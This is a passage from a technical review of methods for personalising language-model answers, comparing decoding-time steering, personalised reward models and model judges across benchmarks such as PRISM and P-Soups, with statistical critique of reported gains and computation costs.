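Much of the gain may not be personal either. For five of the simulated users, Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues also tried other users' directions. The user's own direction rated higher in every setting, but only by 32 to 105 points, equivalent to winning 55% to 65% of comparisons. The gain over the unsteered model was around 240 or 250 points. If those ratings are comparable, another person's direction would provide more than half of the benefit, perhaps because most people ask for similar improvements. Reversing a user's own direction did much worse, by up to 282 points, but reversing a generally helpful direction would also do harm.

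### What a new user has to supply

All these methods avoid training a full model for each person, and Drift, EXACT and UPSHIFT train no model weights. Most of the methods instead need annotated choices, but CARD and UPSHIFT use other records of the user's behaviour.

| Method | Trained in advance | What the user supplies | Starting point without a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | shared features | 10 to 20 choices | zero weights, so no steering |
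| VPL | encoder and reward model | 2 to 8 choices in its language tests | a generic user summary |
| PAL | answer space and prototypes | choices, more with more prototypes | the average earlier user |
| Drift | nothing | 50 to 100 choices | the unsteered model |
| EXACT | nothing | about 16 choices in the PRISM test | the unsteered model |
| CARD | group adapters and two matrices | past writing | no group until there is some writing |
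| UPSHIFT | nothing | conversations with feedback, 60 in the test | the unsteered model |

Methods that train nothing in advance have no default for a new user. Starting from PAL's average user is safer, but it brings back the pooled preference that personalisation was supposed to replace. Users who want something different still have to say so in a first conversation.

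## How accurately a reward model or a model judge predicts one person's preference

A decoding method needs a signal that scores how well possible continuations suit a user, whether the user's preference comes from their words or their past choices. This signal could be, for example, a reward model or the base model's own probabilities. If the scores don't match the user's preferences, the method steers the answer the wrong way. The usual test takes pairs of answers, one of which is known to suit the user better, and counts how often the signal ranks that one higher, compared with 50% for guessing.

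### Answers that meet or miss a user's own criteria

A reward model can do well on such a test without any information about the user, by picking the better-written answer. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is designed to remove this shortcut. It uses 2,830 questions about arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user and with a list of about five criteria for what that user wanted. For a question about a problem at work, one criterion was communication with the supervisor. Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each question, one that followed the criteria and one that deliberately avoided them.

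Five annotators then rated the answers from 1 to 5. The answers written to meet the user's criteria scored about 4.9 for meeting them, and the answers written to avoid them scored about 1.5. Both kinds scored at least 4.3 for factuality, relevance and helpfulness, but the answers that avoided the criteria scored 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on all three. Because of this small difference in quality, a reward model could still gain some accuracy by picking the generally better answer.

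| Model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3% | 70.7% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 70.9% | 66.8% |
| InternLM2 7B, a general reward model | 66.0% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| VPL | 58.3% | 67.3% | 67.0% |
| PAL | 48.8% | 49.3% | 51.5% |

Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, with 75.94% on lifestyle questions. It had also written the answers, which may have helped. The fine-tuned personalised models, including VPL and PAL, scored from about 49% to 68%.

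However, the main test withheld the user's profile, a selection of ten past posts, because standard reward models are trained to read only a question and an answer. The scores therefore show how often general judgments of answer quality match one person's criteria. They are also a poor guide to VPL and PAL as designed, because both normally learn from a person's past choices. The benchmark has only one question per user, so Ma and colleagues had to rebuild both methods to work from text descriptions.

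When Ma and colleagues added the profile to the input, general reward models became less accurate. They then trained a separate model to turn the profile into a list of likely criteria for each question. With that list, accuracy recovered and was often higher than without a profile. Among the personalised models built on Llama 3.1 8B, a profile improved 12 of 15 results. On lifestyle questions, VPL's accuracy rose from 67% to 71% and PAL's from 49% to 57%. On the smaller Llama 3.2 3B the effect was mixed, and PAL's accuracy on lifestyle questions fell from 57% to 51%.

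When Gemini 3 Flash received the user's true criteria, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%. This is partly a result of the test's design, since the same criteria had shaped the answers. But it suggests that a current model can easily check an answer against a known preference, and that the hard part is learning the preference.

### Choices that real people made

No user chose between the answers in that benchmark. The similarly named PersonalRewardBench uses real choices by 723 PRISM participants and 131 visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing anonymous chatbots. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) built it in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*. They kept only users with at least five comparisons and questions on which tastes could plausibly differ. To make the benchmark hard, they also kept only pairs of answers on which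 five model judges disagreed.

SynthesizeMe uses a model to generate possible reasons for each of a user's past choices. It keeps the reasons that help predict the user's other choices and condenses them into a short persona. It then gives a model judge the persona and a few of the user's most informative choices. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) goes further by training a reward model to write a new persona and scoring guide for each question. The table gives results for 8-billion-parameter Llama models.

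| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge, told nothing about the user | 53.7% | 52.8% |
| Model judge with SynthesizeMe | 61.6% | 55.2% |
| VPL | 54.9% | 58.2% |
| PAL | 56.7% | 54.2% |
| One reward model for everyone | 68.3% | 64.3% |
| One reward model plus SynthesizeMe | 69.7% | 62.7% |
| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, averaging many scores | 75.9% | 68.1% |

A single reward model for everyone beat VPL and PAL by 6 to 13 points. It had an advantage because Ryan and colleagues trained it on the full, unfiltered data from the same two sources. Even so, much of what is predictable about these users' preferences is evidently shared with other users. Adding personas to this reward model changed its accuracy by less than the margin of error.

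The personas were rather generic. Ryan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare them with PRISM participants' own descriptions of what they wanted from a chatbot. Of the personas written by the largest model, it judged 56% a strong match for the right participant and 46% to 47% a strong match for a random other participant.

P-GenRM's last row averages 16 scores based on the user's own record and eight based on similar users. Scores based only on similar users were much less accurate, at 66.9% and 57.7%, so the user's own record matters. But each kind of information adds little by itself. In a test on part of PRISM, OpenAI's o3 predicted 62.4% of choices with no information about the user, 63.3% with demographics and 64.2% with the user's written instructions for the assistant. Combining those instructions with an inferred persona and the user's own weights for qualities such as factuality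 gave 66.2%. On Chatbot Arena, Ryan and colleagues found that each additional past choice, up to the 15 tested, raised SynthesizeMe's accuracy by about 0.8 points.

It is hard to know how much individuals' preferences differ. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) ranked chatbots separately for each of 115 active Chatbot Arena users and compared these rankings with the overall one. The average correlation was 0.04 under one standard rating method and 0.43 under another. Both methods scored the same votes, so a gap this large suggests that much of the apparent variation between users is noise from small samples.

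People also disagree with themselves. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. This puts a ceiling on any predictor, and a short calculation shows roughly where it lies. Suppose a person picks their favourite of each pair 80% of the time, independently on each occasion. The two choices then agree with probability

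$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$$

and a predictor that always names the favourite is right 80% of the time. Alternatively, the person might be certain about 36% of the pairs and toss a coin for the rest. The two choices again agree 68% of the time, but now no predictor can exceed 68%. Other patterns of inconsistency fall in between, so the ceiling for these participants was somewhere from 68% to 80%. It is higher for clear preferences, which is why the researchers tested their models only on pairs where someone had called one answer "much better".

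### Models that judge on behalf of a described person

Researchers often replace the user with a language model that reads a description of the user and picks an answer. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) compared the model's answers with those of the real people. GPT-4 matched them 73% of the time on PRISM, 64% on opinion surveys and 59% on reactions to distressing news articles. It reached 95% on a set of Reddit posts, but one option in that set openly reflected the description, so the task was closer to reading comprehension.

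Dong and colleagues attribute the judges' errors to personas that contain too little relevant information. Knowing that someone is a doctor, for example, tells you little about what they like to drink. Their PRISM results suggest that GPT-4 was predicting which answer most people would prefer, even when it had the full profile. It was right in 720 of 991 cases with the full profile and in 723 of 995 with only the least informative item, or 73% both times. This probably also explains why model judges do so much worse on PersonalRewardBench, which leaves out the pairs on which judges agree. On the opinion surveys, however, the full profile raised agreement from 59% to 63%.

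Asking for a confidence score from 1 to 100 helped with the strongest models. When GPT-4 gave a score of at least 80, it was right 91% of the time on PRISM and 80% on the surveys. But it was that confident in only 12% and 16% of cases, respectively, and its accuracy in the remaining cases was 70% and 60%. GPT-3.5's confidence was not informative on the surveys. Even with only the least informative profile item, GPT-4's confident verdicts on PRISM were right 88% of the time, so its confidence seems mainly to reflect how easy a pair is rather than how much the profile reveals about the person.

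On 300 survey questions, a majority vote of three human strangers given the same profiles as GPT-4 was right 63% of the time, compared with 62% for GPT-4. The profiles, rather than the judge, seem to limit accuracy.

Examples of a person's own judgments are somewhat more informative. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026; unrelated to the decoding method Persona-judge) collected 4,200 judgments from 32 trained annotators, who could choose either answer or remain neutral. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Models given no information about the annotator averaged 45% accuracy on harmlessness and 50% on helpfulness. Accuracy was highest overall, at 58% and 56%, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given eight of the annotator's past judgments and the spoken reasons for them. Logs of clicks and reading times are easier to collect but usually lowered accuracy.

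Across all settings, the method did not reliably beat a rule that always predicts the person's most frequent response. Its accuracy fell the more often an annotator disagreed with the others, so it was least accurate for the people personalisation is supposed to help. When an annotator disagreed with the majority, the models were right 36% to 37% of the time, barely better than guessing.

*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges with people using a real product. The product infers a researcher's interests from chosen papers, suggests ways to tailor a literature report and then writes it. In tests with simulated users, model judges chose the personalised suggestions over generic ones 91% to 95% of the time. But five real users of an early version liked both kinds of suggestion about equally.

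In later interviews, 21 computer scientists were satisfied with 73% of the tool's profiles, suggestions and personalised passages. Balepur and colleagues gave four model judges the same material and asked them to predict which outputs the users had disliked. None did significantly better than a baseline that always gave the more common answer. Only two of 31 papers on personalisation at ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology, included studies with real end users.

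### How errors limit what decoding can gain

An error rate translates directly into lost benefit. Suppose a program must choose between two answers, and the user gains one unit from the better one and nothing from the other. A random choice gives half a unit on average, and a signal with accuracy $a$ gives $a$ units. The signal therefore captures

$$\frac{a - 1/2}{1 - 1/2} = 2a - 1$$

of the improvement that a perfect signal would bring. At an accuracy of 76% this is 52%, and at 60% it is only 20%. Giving the reward more weight cannot recover the rest, because the program then just follows the same mistaken verdicts more firmly.

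This is somewhat pessimistic, because a signal makes most of its mistakes on close pairs, where they cost little. A standard way to allow for this is to assume that the signal $s$ and the user's true reward $r$ both follow bell curves across the possible answers, with correlation $\rho$. If both are measured in standard deviations from their averages, then

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid s] = \rho\, s, \qquad a = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

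The first equation applies to any rule that chooses answers by the signal alone. If the chosen answers score two standard deviations above average on the signal, the user's true reward rises by only $2\rho$ on average. The table shows the share of the possible improvement under each assumption.

| Accuracy of the signal | 50% | 55% | 60% | 68% | 76% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every mistake costs the same | 0% | 10% | 20% | 36% | 52% | 80% |
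| Mistakes fall mostly on close pairs | 0% | 16% | 31% | 54% | 73% | 95% |

Personalisation has to do better than a reward model shared by all users. On PRISM, the shared model is 64.3% accurate and P-GenRM's best result is 68.1%. That improvement would raise the captured share from 29% to 36% under the first assumption, and from 43% to 54% under the second. Drift reached 56% to 61% accuracy in Yu and colleagues' PRISM test, which would put the share between about 12% and 34%.

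These shares may be too low, because recorded choices are noisy. If people pick their true favourite 80% of the time, a signal that matches 68% of their recorded choices identifies their true favourite 80% of the time.

These estimates can also be too high, since the calculation assumes that the correlation $\rho$ is the same for every answer the program might reach. Strong steering leads to unusual text, on which the reward model has had little training, so the correlation there can disappear or turn negative. Steering token by token adds a further risk because a systematic error, such as rewarding length when the person wants detail, pushes every token in the same direction, whereas random errors partly cancel over a long answer.

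### Why a more accurate signal may not give better answers

Ma and colleagues measured how well accuracy on their benchmark predicts the quality of new answers. They used six reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. In a second test, they trained that model on each reward. A larger Qwen model scored the new answers from 0 to 1 against the user's true criteria. Without a reward model, the average score was 0.14.

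| Reward model | Accuracy | Best of 16 | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The most accurate reward model produced the best answers, but the least accurate one came second in both tests. The rank correlation between accuracy and answer quality was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for training. Ma and colleagues call their benchmark a faithful predictor because PersonalRewardBench did worse, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. But with only six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

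Earlier work on general reward models found a similar gap. In a synthetic setting, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found a weak positive link between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the trained policy, and equally accurate reward models could produce policies that performed quite differently. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several other studies in which more accurate reward models did not reliably produce better language models.

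*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence for personalised decoding. They measured accuracy on pairs of summaries twice, first using the reward model alone on complete texts, then using the full ARGS score, which also includes the base model's log-probability, summed over every token. In the table, LoRE gives each user a personal mixture of shared reward models, and MPU trains a small network for each user.

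| Reward model | Reward alone | Whole decoding score |
|---|---|---|
| LoRE | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| MPU | 76.8% | 55.1% |
| One for everyone | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 60.7% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 49.7% |
| None (base model only) | – | 64.6% |

LoRE kept nearly all of its accuracy. With every other method, the decoding score ranked the summaries less accurately than the base model's probabilities alone. A likely reason is that these methods score unfinished text unreliably, a weakness Rashid and colleagues identified in ARGS. Across methods and base models, the rank correlation between the two accuracies was only 0.08 to 0.31.

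Results depend on the decoding rule as well as the reward signal. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) applied Controlled Decoding to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Results got worse with one reward model and hardly improved with another, and more training data did not help. The paper attributes this to the helper that forecasts the final reward. ARGS does not use this forecasting step.

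Rezk and colleagues also compared generated text with what users had written. Models wrote titles for research abstracts, which were scored by word overlap with the author's own title. Reward models whose accuracy differed by 20 points led to almost identical overlap. For base models with at least 3 billion parameters, every reward-guided method did worse than putting some of the user's past choices in the prompt. With 7 billion parameters, retrieving the most relevant past choices beat the best reward-guided method by about three points on ROUGE-1. Overlap with one title is a narrow measure of what an author would like, but it doesn't depend on another model's prediction of that person's preferences.

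## What the head-to-head results show

Nearly every method discussed so far beat its rivals in the paper that introduced it, so those papers don't show which family works better. The easiest pair to compare is PAD, which relies on a trained reward model, and Persona-judge, which uses only the base model's probabilities. Both come from one group at Zhejiang University, which tested them on the same P-Soups prompts and base model. In the Persona-judge paper, Zhang and colleagues also reused nearly all of the baseline results that Chen and colleagues had published with PAD. Of the 52 helpfulness and harmlessness figures that both papers print for the unsteered model and eight rival methods, 51 are identical. Zhang and colleagues left out PAD's own results, but these can be added directly to their table.

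### PAD and Persona-judge side by side

Two reward models, ArmoRM and one other, each scored the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the mean reward in this table is the average of those four scores. The win rates are how often GPT-4 preferred an answer over the unsteered model's answer.

| Method | Qualities requested | Mean reward | GPT-4, helpful | GPT-4, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
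| Unsteered model | none | 0.87 | – | – |
| Plain prompt | one at a time | 0.80 | 70% | 90% |
| Plain prompt | three at once | 0.82 | 70% | 87% |
| MetaAligner | one at a time | 1.00 | 79% | 71% |
| PAD | one at a time | 0.99 | 74% | 92% |
| PAD | three at once | 0.85 | 63% | 87% |
| Persona-judge | two at once | 0.93 | 84% | 98% |

PAD gets a higher mean reward than Persona-judge when steering for one quality at a time, but a lower one when steering for three at once. Persona-judge wins in both settings when GPT-4 is the evaluator.

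The three rows describe different tasks. In the one-at-a-time setting, PAD produced one set of answers to be helpful and another to be harmless, and each set had to do well only on its own quality. Persona-judge had to achieve both in a single answer, which is harder. In the three-at-once setting, PAD's answers also had to be funny, while Persona-judge's did not. The fair comparison would be with PAD steering for helpfulness and harmlessness together. Chen and colleagues tested pairs of qualities but published those results only as a plot. GPT-4's grading task also differed, since its sample instructions named the quality to grade for Persona-judge but not for PAD.

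Averaging the four reward scores makes the comparison less reliable because their scales differ. Across the methods in the two papers, ArmoRM's harmlessness score stays between 0.88 and 1.01, while the second model's helpfulness score ranges from −0.72 to 1.75. A method can therefore raise its average far more through the second model's scores than through ArmoRM's. PAD's average is about 0.055 higher than Persona-judge's, almost entirely because of the second model's harmlessness score (1.03 against 0.82). Multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 100 would give Persona-judge the higher average, even though the answers would be the same.

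The win rates don't have that problem, but they come from only 50 prompts. The ten-point gap in helpfulness is a difference of five answers, and the six-point gap in harmlessness is a difference of three. The standard error on the helpfulness gap is about eight points.

Zhang and colleagues took MetaAligner's mean of 0.84 for three qualities at once from the PAD paper. Its mean for one quality at a time, an easier task, was 1.00, which would have beaten Persona-judge's 0.93. They also tested ARGS, which uses an ordinary reward model for each quality. GPT-4 preferred its answers 74% of the time for helpfulness and 94% for harmlessness, almost exactly PAD's figures. PAD's personalised reward model seems to add little for qualities that already have a reward model of their own, but it has the advantage of covering many preferences with one model.

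The two measures often rank the methods differently. Across the 13 steered rows in Chen and colleagues' P-Soups results, the rank correlation between mean reward and GPT-4's average win rate on the same two qualities is only about 0.28, so which method wins in this table depends mostly on the measure. Plain prompting, for example, gives a lower mean reward than the unsteered model, yet GPT-4 judges the prompted answers better about four times out of five.

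### How close a plain prompt comes

Chen and colleagues tested preference prompting under the same conditions as PAD. When all three qualities were requested, preference prompting had an overall win rate of 76% on P-Soups, compared with 78% for PAD. On HelpSteer2, the rates were 60% and 69%. The results for each quality are more informative than these averages.

| Qualities requested | Quality graded | P-Soups: prompt | P-Soups: PAD | HelpSteer2: prompt | HelpSteer2: PAD |
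|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | Helpful | 70% | 74% | 56% | 62% |
| One at a time | Harmless | 90% | 92% | 82% | 87% |
| One at a time | Humour | 74% | 88% | 86% | 92% |
| Three at once | Helpful | 70% | 63% | 51% | 43% |
| Three at once | Harmless | 87% | 87% | 82% | 77% |
| Three at once | Humour | 71% | 83% | 47% | 88% |

PAD leads in all six comparisons on a single quality, usually by a few points. With three qualities at once, it leads only on humour. The prompt scores higher on helpfulness in both datasets and at least as high on harmlessness.

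The humour figures for HelpSteer2 suggest that PAD is good at maintaining one preference when others are added. When the prompt asked only for humour, GPT-4 preferred the result 86% of the time. When it also asked for helpfulness and harmlessness, that fell to 47%, apparently because the model neglected humour. PAD's rate fell only from 92% to 88%. However, prompting lost just three points on P-Soups, so the problem doesn't occur on every dataset.

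The two-point gap on P-Soups is far too small for a test of this size to detect. Reliably telling 76% from 78% would take about 7,000 independent GPT-4 verdicts on each method. Detecting the nine-point gap on HelpSteer2 would take about 440 per method, which is feasible with the 1,000 prompts that Chen and colleagues list for that dataset.

Persona-judge's margin over a prompt looks larger, since it won 72% of direct comparisons on this base model and 86% of those on helpfulness. But the results against the unsteered model imply a smaller margin. Persona-judge beat that model 84% of the time, which is odds of 5.25 to 1, and the prompt beat it 70% of the time, or 2.33 to 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, dividing the first odds by the second gives 2.25 to 1, so Persona-judge should beat the prompt 69% of the time. Chance could account for much of the difference between 69% and 86%. The direct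 test also required nine qualities at once, and a single prompt that lists nine demands is easier to beat than one that lists one or three.

### When other groups rerun the methods

Luo and colleagues reran four older methods that amplify a preference prompt, alongside their own method, MATO. They had every reason to make MATO look good but little reason to favour one older method over another, so their results are useful for comparing the older four. The table shows how far each method's average score, out of 5, was above or below that of the plain prompt. The first number uses GPT-4o's scores and the second uses Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

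| Base model | Linear Alignment | Context Steering | Amulet | OPAD | MATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | +0.02 / −0.02 | −0.19 / −0.11 | −0.47 / −0.32 | +0.19 / +0.11 | +0.21 / +0.14 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.29 / −0.14 | −0.73 / −0.57 | −1.01 / −0.78 | −0.08 / −0.03 | +0.16 / +0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.10 / −0.10 | −0.45 / −0.38 | −1.05 / −0.80 | +0.06 / +0.01 | +0.11 / +0.06 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.00 / −0.02 | −0.19 / −0.16 | −0.40 / −0.37 | +0.09 / +0.09 | +0.11 / +0.09 |

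Context Steering and Amulet, which amplify the effect of a preference prompt, did worse than the prompt alone on all four models and with both judges. Linear Alignment roughly matched the prompt on the Qwen models and did worse on the Llamas. Only OPAD and MATO tended to improve on it, and only slightly. On the two 8-billion-parameter models, adding the preferences to the prompt raised the average score from GPT-4o by 0.53 and 0.61. The best decoding method added another 0.11.

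This is not quite a replication, because Context Steering and Amulet were designed for one short preference and Luo and colleagues put four into a single prompt. Four preferences probably call for a lower contrast strength, as OPAD's detailed role descriptions did. The results are stronger evidence against running these methods as an ordinary user would, with the published settings and several preferences at once, than against amplification itself.

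Drift fared little better in Yu and colleagues' tests on choices that real people had made. On PRISM, it did only slightly better than putting the user's past choices in the prompt. On choices between summaries, it beat that method by about a point with Llama and 1.6 with Qwen, but trailed it by more than five with Gemma. Yu and colleagues also trained a reward model for each user, which did worse than past choices in the prompt in five of six cases. Among the works discussed here, only Song and colleagues' tested PAD independently, on a headline-writing task. PAD did slightly better than the unpersonalised model but worse than putting past texts in the prompt. None of these groups reran Persona-judge.

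### Seven methods and one person's tolerance for toxic language

Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Global Norm*, had no single favourite to promote. They compared seven ways of fitting a model's answers to how much toxic language each user tolerates, all on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. PRISM participants had rated chatbot responses from 0 to 100, and Perspective API, an automatic classifier, scored those responses for six kinds of toxicity, such as insults, threats and profanity. The sensitivity of user $u$ to category $c$ is then

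$$s_{u,c} = \frac{\sum_r d_{u,r}\,\tau_c(r)}{\sum_r d_{u,r}}, \qquad d_{u,r} = 1 - \frac{\rho_{u,r}}{100}$$

where $\rho_{u,r}$ is the user's rating of response $r$ and $\tau_c(r)$ is its toxicity. Responses that the user disliked count for more.

The formula can score a user who tolerates toxicity as more sensitive to it than a user who dislikes it. Suppose one user rates two responses at 90, one with a toxicity of 0.4 and the other with none. The formula gives both responses the same weight, so this user's sensitivity is 0.2. A second user rates a mildly toxic response, at 0.04, as 0 and a clean one as 100. This user's sensitivity is 0.04, one fifth of the first user's. Diaconescu and colleagues acknowledge that the profiles may partly reflect which responses people happened to see.

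The test used 200 prompts, from harmless controls to borderline requests, and three random seeds. For each answer, the researchers measured the distance between its six toxicity scores and those of the response the user had rated highest. The table shows how much each method reduced that distance relative to the unsteered model, with the standard deviation across seeds. The last column shows whether the reductions were in the categories the individual user was most sensitive to.

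| Method | What it does | Reduction | Fits the individual? |
|---|---|---|---|
| URIAL | adds a safety instruction and three examples to the prompt | 47.4% ± 7.0 | near chance |
| PCAA | adds a steering direction to the model's activations | 34.6% ± 0.9 | yes |
| CGD | scores candidate tokens with a toxicity classifier | 33.6% ± 8.5 | yes |
| CRR-L1 | picks the closest of eight complete answers | 31.2% ± 3.9 | yes |
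| EADS | amplifies the difference between a polite and a toxic prompt | 28.9% ± 5.2 | near chance |
| CRR-M | as CRR-L1, allowing for correlated categories | 28.5% ± 3.9 | yes |
| PBPO | has a second model rewrite the request | 28.4% ± 8.6 | near chance |

Prompting again performed best by a wide margin, but most of its effect was general rather than specific to each user. To separate the general effect from the personalized one, Diaconescu and colleagues took each user's reductions by category, subtracted the average pattern across users, and checked whether the remainder matched that user's profile. They then shuffled the profiles among users to get a chance baseline. URIAL, EADS and PBPO scored close to chance, so they mainly made answers cleaner for everyone. One reason may be that URIAL and EADS use only the user's single most sensitive category, while CGD weights all six.

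CGD and EADS are closely related to the two families. CGD works like ARGS, with a toxicity classifier in place of the reward model, and EADS contrasts two prompted runs of the base model. CGD did 4.7 points better than EADS, but that difference is smaller than the spread between seeds for either method. EADS was erratic. At the strength used in the main test, it reduced the distance by only 2.1% in a preliminary run with another seed, and at low strengths it made the answers worse by up to 25%. CGD also had a narrow range of usable strengths. Raising its strength by half nearly tripled its perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, from 2.6 to 7.5.

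These gains came with losses on other measures. URIAL scored lowest on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of academic knowledge, and PBPO scored only slightly higher. EADS kept the most knowledge and had the lowest perplexity, though low perplexity is only a rough sign of fluency, since dull or repetitive text also scores well. Rewriting a request can also change its meaning. One user's prompt about men "being falsely accused of sexual harassment" became one about unjust accusations of "sexual misconduct", and the answer moved 67% further from the response the user had preferred. URIAL left the request unchanged and brought the answer 65% closer.

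The methods also performed differently across racial and ethnic groups, which the averages don't show. URIAL worked well for White and mixed-race participants and CGD for Asian and Hispanic participants, while PBPO did worse than no steering for mixed-race participants. The groups varied in size, so these differences are tentative.

Diaconescu and colleagues call all seven methods training-free, but they use the term loosely. CGD and both CRR methods use a trained toxicity classifier, and PCAA fits a small preference model to PRISM choices. A different classifier graded the answers from the one that steered them, but the two may still share blind spots, such as treating a mention of a minority group as an insult.

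### What the reward scores measure

PAD's helpfulness and harmlessness scores are less independent, because the models that graded its answers resemble those that labelled most of its training data. The second helpfulness model and its harmlessness counterpart, which supply half of the mean in the first table, are also old. Both are versions of GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019. Luo and colleagues used the same helpfulness model in 2026 to test how well MATO balances helpfulness and humour. A small scorer that has been public for years is convenient, but it is a doubtful measure of whether a much more capable model has given a helpful answer.

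ArmoRM is newer and stronger, but it too is poor at recognising what suits a particular person. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model write many candidate answers for each task in nine datasets, including product recommendations and answers to personal questions. Picking the candidate that overlapped most with what the user had actually written gave steadily better results as the number of candidates grew. When ArmoRM or any of three other general reward models picked instead, the results stopped improving almost at once and achieved only a small part of the possible gain.

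Some of that possible gain is luck, since the highest of many overlap scores rises with the number of candidates even if they all suit the user equally well. But luck can't explain all of it. Ma and colleagues trained a tiny ranking model, with 1 to 30 million parameters, on the base model's internal activations. It picked better answers than all four reward models on every dataset, without ever seeing the user's own text for the test questions. The general reward models therefore missed something about the user that could be detected. Amulet's wins in its own paper were mostly on ArmoRM scores, which may help explain why the method looked so much worse when GPT-4o and Claude graded it against several preferences.

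### What the model judges measure

Different judges tend to rank methods in the same order but agree less on absolute success rates. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment and Multi-Perspective Reasoning* (2026), two judges from different model families ranked personalised models almost identically over 10,000 paired judgments, with a rank correlation of 0.945, though they differed in severity by about one point. Luo and colleagues' results show the same pattern. With the plain prompt, Qwen3 8B's answers satisfied all four preferences 70% of the time when GPT-4o was the judge and 47% when Claude was.

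Agreement between judges is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because two language models can both favour long, well-organised answers even when the user doesn't. A judge is more reliable when it is told exactly what the user wanted. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma and colleagues report that a Qwen judge given each user's criteria agreed with human raters on 97.5% of pairs, although one answer in each pair had been written to miss those criteria.

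In the comparisons of PAD, Persona-judge and MATO, the researchers attached preferences to prompts rather than taking them from real users. A question about visiting Okinawa, for example, might come with a request for facts or jokes. Some of the 107 preferences in MATO's main test are matters of taste, such as "formal" or "bullet points". Others are things nearly everybody wants, including "trustworthy", "grammatically correct" and "no severe errors", so a method can raise its personalisation score just by writing better answers. The list also includes "self-pitying", "touchy" and "unstable", which few people would want from an assistant.

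Stated preferences like these test whether a method can follow an instruction, which is a fair test for a user who does type "be concise and funny". The test provides little evidence about whether users are happier with the result, since nobody asked for the answers or had any use for them. The answers are also short: Chen and colleagues give a limit of 128 new tokens, roughly a hundred words (though some of their printed examples are longer), and Yu and colleagues allowed 200. Answers this short leave little room for errors to build up token by token.

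### Tests on newer and larger models

PAD, Persona-judge and the toxicity study all used Llama models from 2024 for their main results, and Yu and colleagues used models from the same year. No comparison includes a base model newer than the Qwen3 series, which came out in 2025. One obstacle to testing newer models is access. Diaconescu and colleagues point out that methods that intervene during generation need the model's token probabilities or internals, while prompting only requires sending text. Outside researchers can usually test prompting and re-ranking on a company's closed model, but not PAD or Amulet.

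The evidence is mixed on whether steering helps less as models get better at following prompts. Zhu and colleagues found that OPAD's benefit shrank on larger versions of Vicuna, a 2023 model. But Luo and colleagues found that MATO's lead over a plain prompt was larger on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, the largest model they tested, than on the 8-billion-parameter version. On the larger model, GPT-4o gave responses an average score of 3.81 with no preferences, 4.24 with a plain prompt, 4.57 with OPAD and 4.63 with MATO. MATO's lead of 0.39 over the prompt was more than three times its lead on the smaller model.

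That is the best sign so far that decoding methods still help a capable model. However, it comes from one model and one judge, and the result for the plain prompt is a little surprising. Going from 8 to 32 billion parameters raised the plain prompt's average score by only 0.05, but raised its score for the worst-served preference from 3.23 to 3.92. Testing with a second judge, or a second model of similar size, would show whether the larger gain is real.

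## Computation, storage and changing preferences

Steering during generation is at best modestly better than just stating the user's preferences in the prompt, so it matters how much computation, memory and upkeep steering requires.

### Time and memory for one answer

Chen and colleagues timed PAD on one H100 graphics processor, with an 8-billion-parameter base model.

| Setting | Time | Relative time | Memory |
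|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model | 120 s | 1.0 | 16,950 MB |
| PAD, always taking the top-scoring token | 256 s | 2.1 | 34,045 MB |
| PAD, drawing tokens at random | 358 s | 3.0 | 34,045 MB |
| PAD's reward model picking the best of 10 answers | 1,250 s | 10.4 | 34,045 MB |

The extra 17,095 MB is about the size of a second 8-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter. PAD's formula needs both a trained and an untrained copy of the reward model, but these differ only by small LoRA matrices, so one set of weights can presumably serve as both if the program switches the matrices off for the untrained copy. This saves memory but not computation, because each token still requires three runs, one for the base model and one for each copy, which fits a slowdown of two to three times.

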